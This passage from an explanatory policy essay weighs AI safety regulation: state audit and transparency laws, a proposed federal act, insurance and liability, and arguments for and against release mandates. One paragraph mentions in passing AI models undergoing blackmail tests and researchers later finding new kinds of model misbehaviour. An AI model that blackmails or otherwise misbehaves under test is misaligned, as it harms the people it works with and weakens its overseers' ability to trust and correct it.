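| Grants, computing credits and preferential contracts | Rivals' free use of research | Proposed; AI Forge offers universities money for related research |
| Share of computing on federal land | Rivals' free use of research | Proposed |
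| Published safety frameworks | Unseen quality | Law in California, New York and Illinois |
| State-approved auditors | Unseen quality | Law in California, with designation rules due by 2028 and the register by 2029; Virginia has ordered a study |
| Compulsory annual audits | Unseen quality | Law in Illinois |
| Insurance for AI agents | Mainly unseen quality | AIUC has raised $15 million |
| Compulsory insurance for catastrophes | Capped losses and rivals' free use of research | Proposed |
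| Shared residual liability | Capped losses, rivals' free use of research, and racing | Proposed |

In June 2026 two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which contains a stronger version of the audits. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that it would require large developers to have audits twice a year, allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and give CAISI $100 million a year. Fines for a violation that lasted a year could reach $365 million, whereas he puts the caps in the state laws at $1 million to $3 million. For three years, the act would also override state laws on model development. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, House members introduced its audit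 and transparency provisions as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

The state laws all govern what outsiders can see. Apart from their modest fines, they don't change what a developer stands to lose, and they do little to reduce the pressure to release a model before a rival does.

### The case for mandates and the reply

The best argument for a mandate comes from a decision that the other policies can't influence. In the earlier example, releasing a model a year sooner was worth $3 billion but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster, so the company should have waited.

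A research grant would not persuade the company to delay the release. An audit might reveal the danger, but most of the victims would not be customers. A fairly priced $2 billion insurance policy would add only $2 million to the cost of the release. Even if five developers with $400 billion each shared liability, their combined expected loss would be $2 billion, less than the $3 billion at stake. Only someone with the power to make the company wait would stop the release. A rule that bound every developer would also keep the careful ones from losing customers to the rest, which is why Amodei wants such a law.

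The tech-right reply starts with what a regulator can know. In this example, waiting is right only if the chance of disaster is above

$3 billion / $5 trillion = 6 in 10,000.

If the risk is really 1 in 100,000, the expected harm from releasing the model is $50 million, and the delay costs 60 times as much as it saves. Nobody can yet measure such a risk accurately enough to tell these cases apart. A cautious official would tend to refuse to approve the release, since the public would blame him for a disaster but would hardly notice the benefits it missed.

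Early rules can also lock in the wrong methods, which is Ball's worry about path dependency. A law written in mid-2025 might well have required models to pass the blackmail tests then in the news. Such a law would have missed the new kinds of misbehaviour that researchers found later. Friedman gives the example of a rule that requires audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models that became dangerous through better design. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard to whether it was used in high-risk settings.

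Mandatory audits also risk regulatory capture. OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws and urged Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, Xinhua reports, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because they would add to a patchwork of standards. Anyone who shares Sacks's suspicions will notice that a leading developer wanted the rules. If an audit cost $5 million a year, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with $50 million in revenue would have to spend a tenth of that revenue on it. Auditors could become another lobby, since compulsory audits guarantee them customers.

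These objections are strongest against laws that prescribe a technical method or apply to small companies. They are much weaker against laws that require developers to admit auditors and report incidents, because such laws leave developers free to change their methods and can be limited to the largest companies. Legislators can also write a rule to expire unless they renew it.

A power to hold back models is harder to defend on these grounds, since someone has to judge the risk each time. Ball fears that a regulator with sole control over releases would use it for political ends, and the Great American AI Act avoids this problem by giving no agency a veto. But the White House had already restricted access to Mythos without a statute. Rejecting a mandate therefore doesn't stop officials from holding back models. A law could at least settle who decides and on what evidence, and let a company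 challenge the decision in court.
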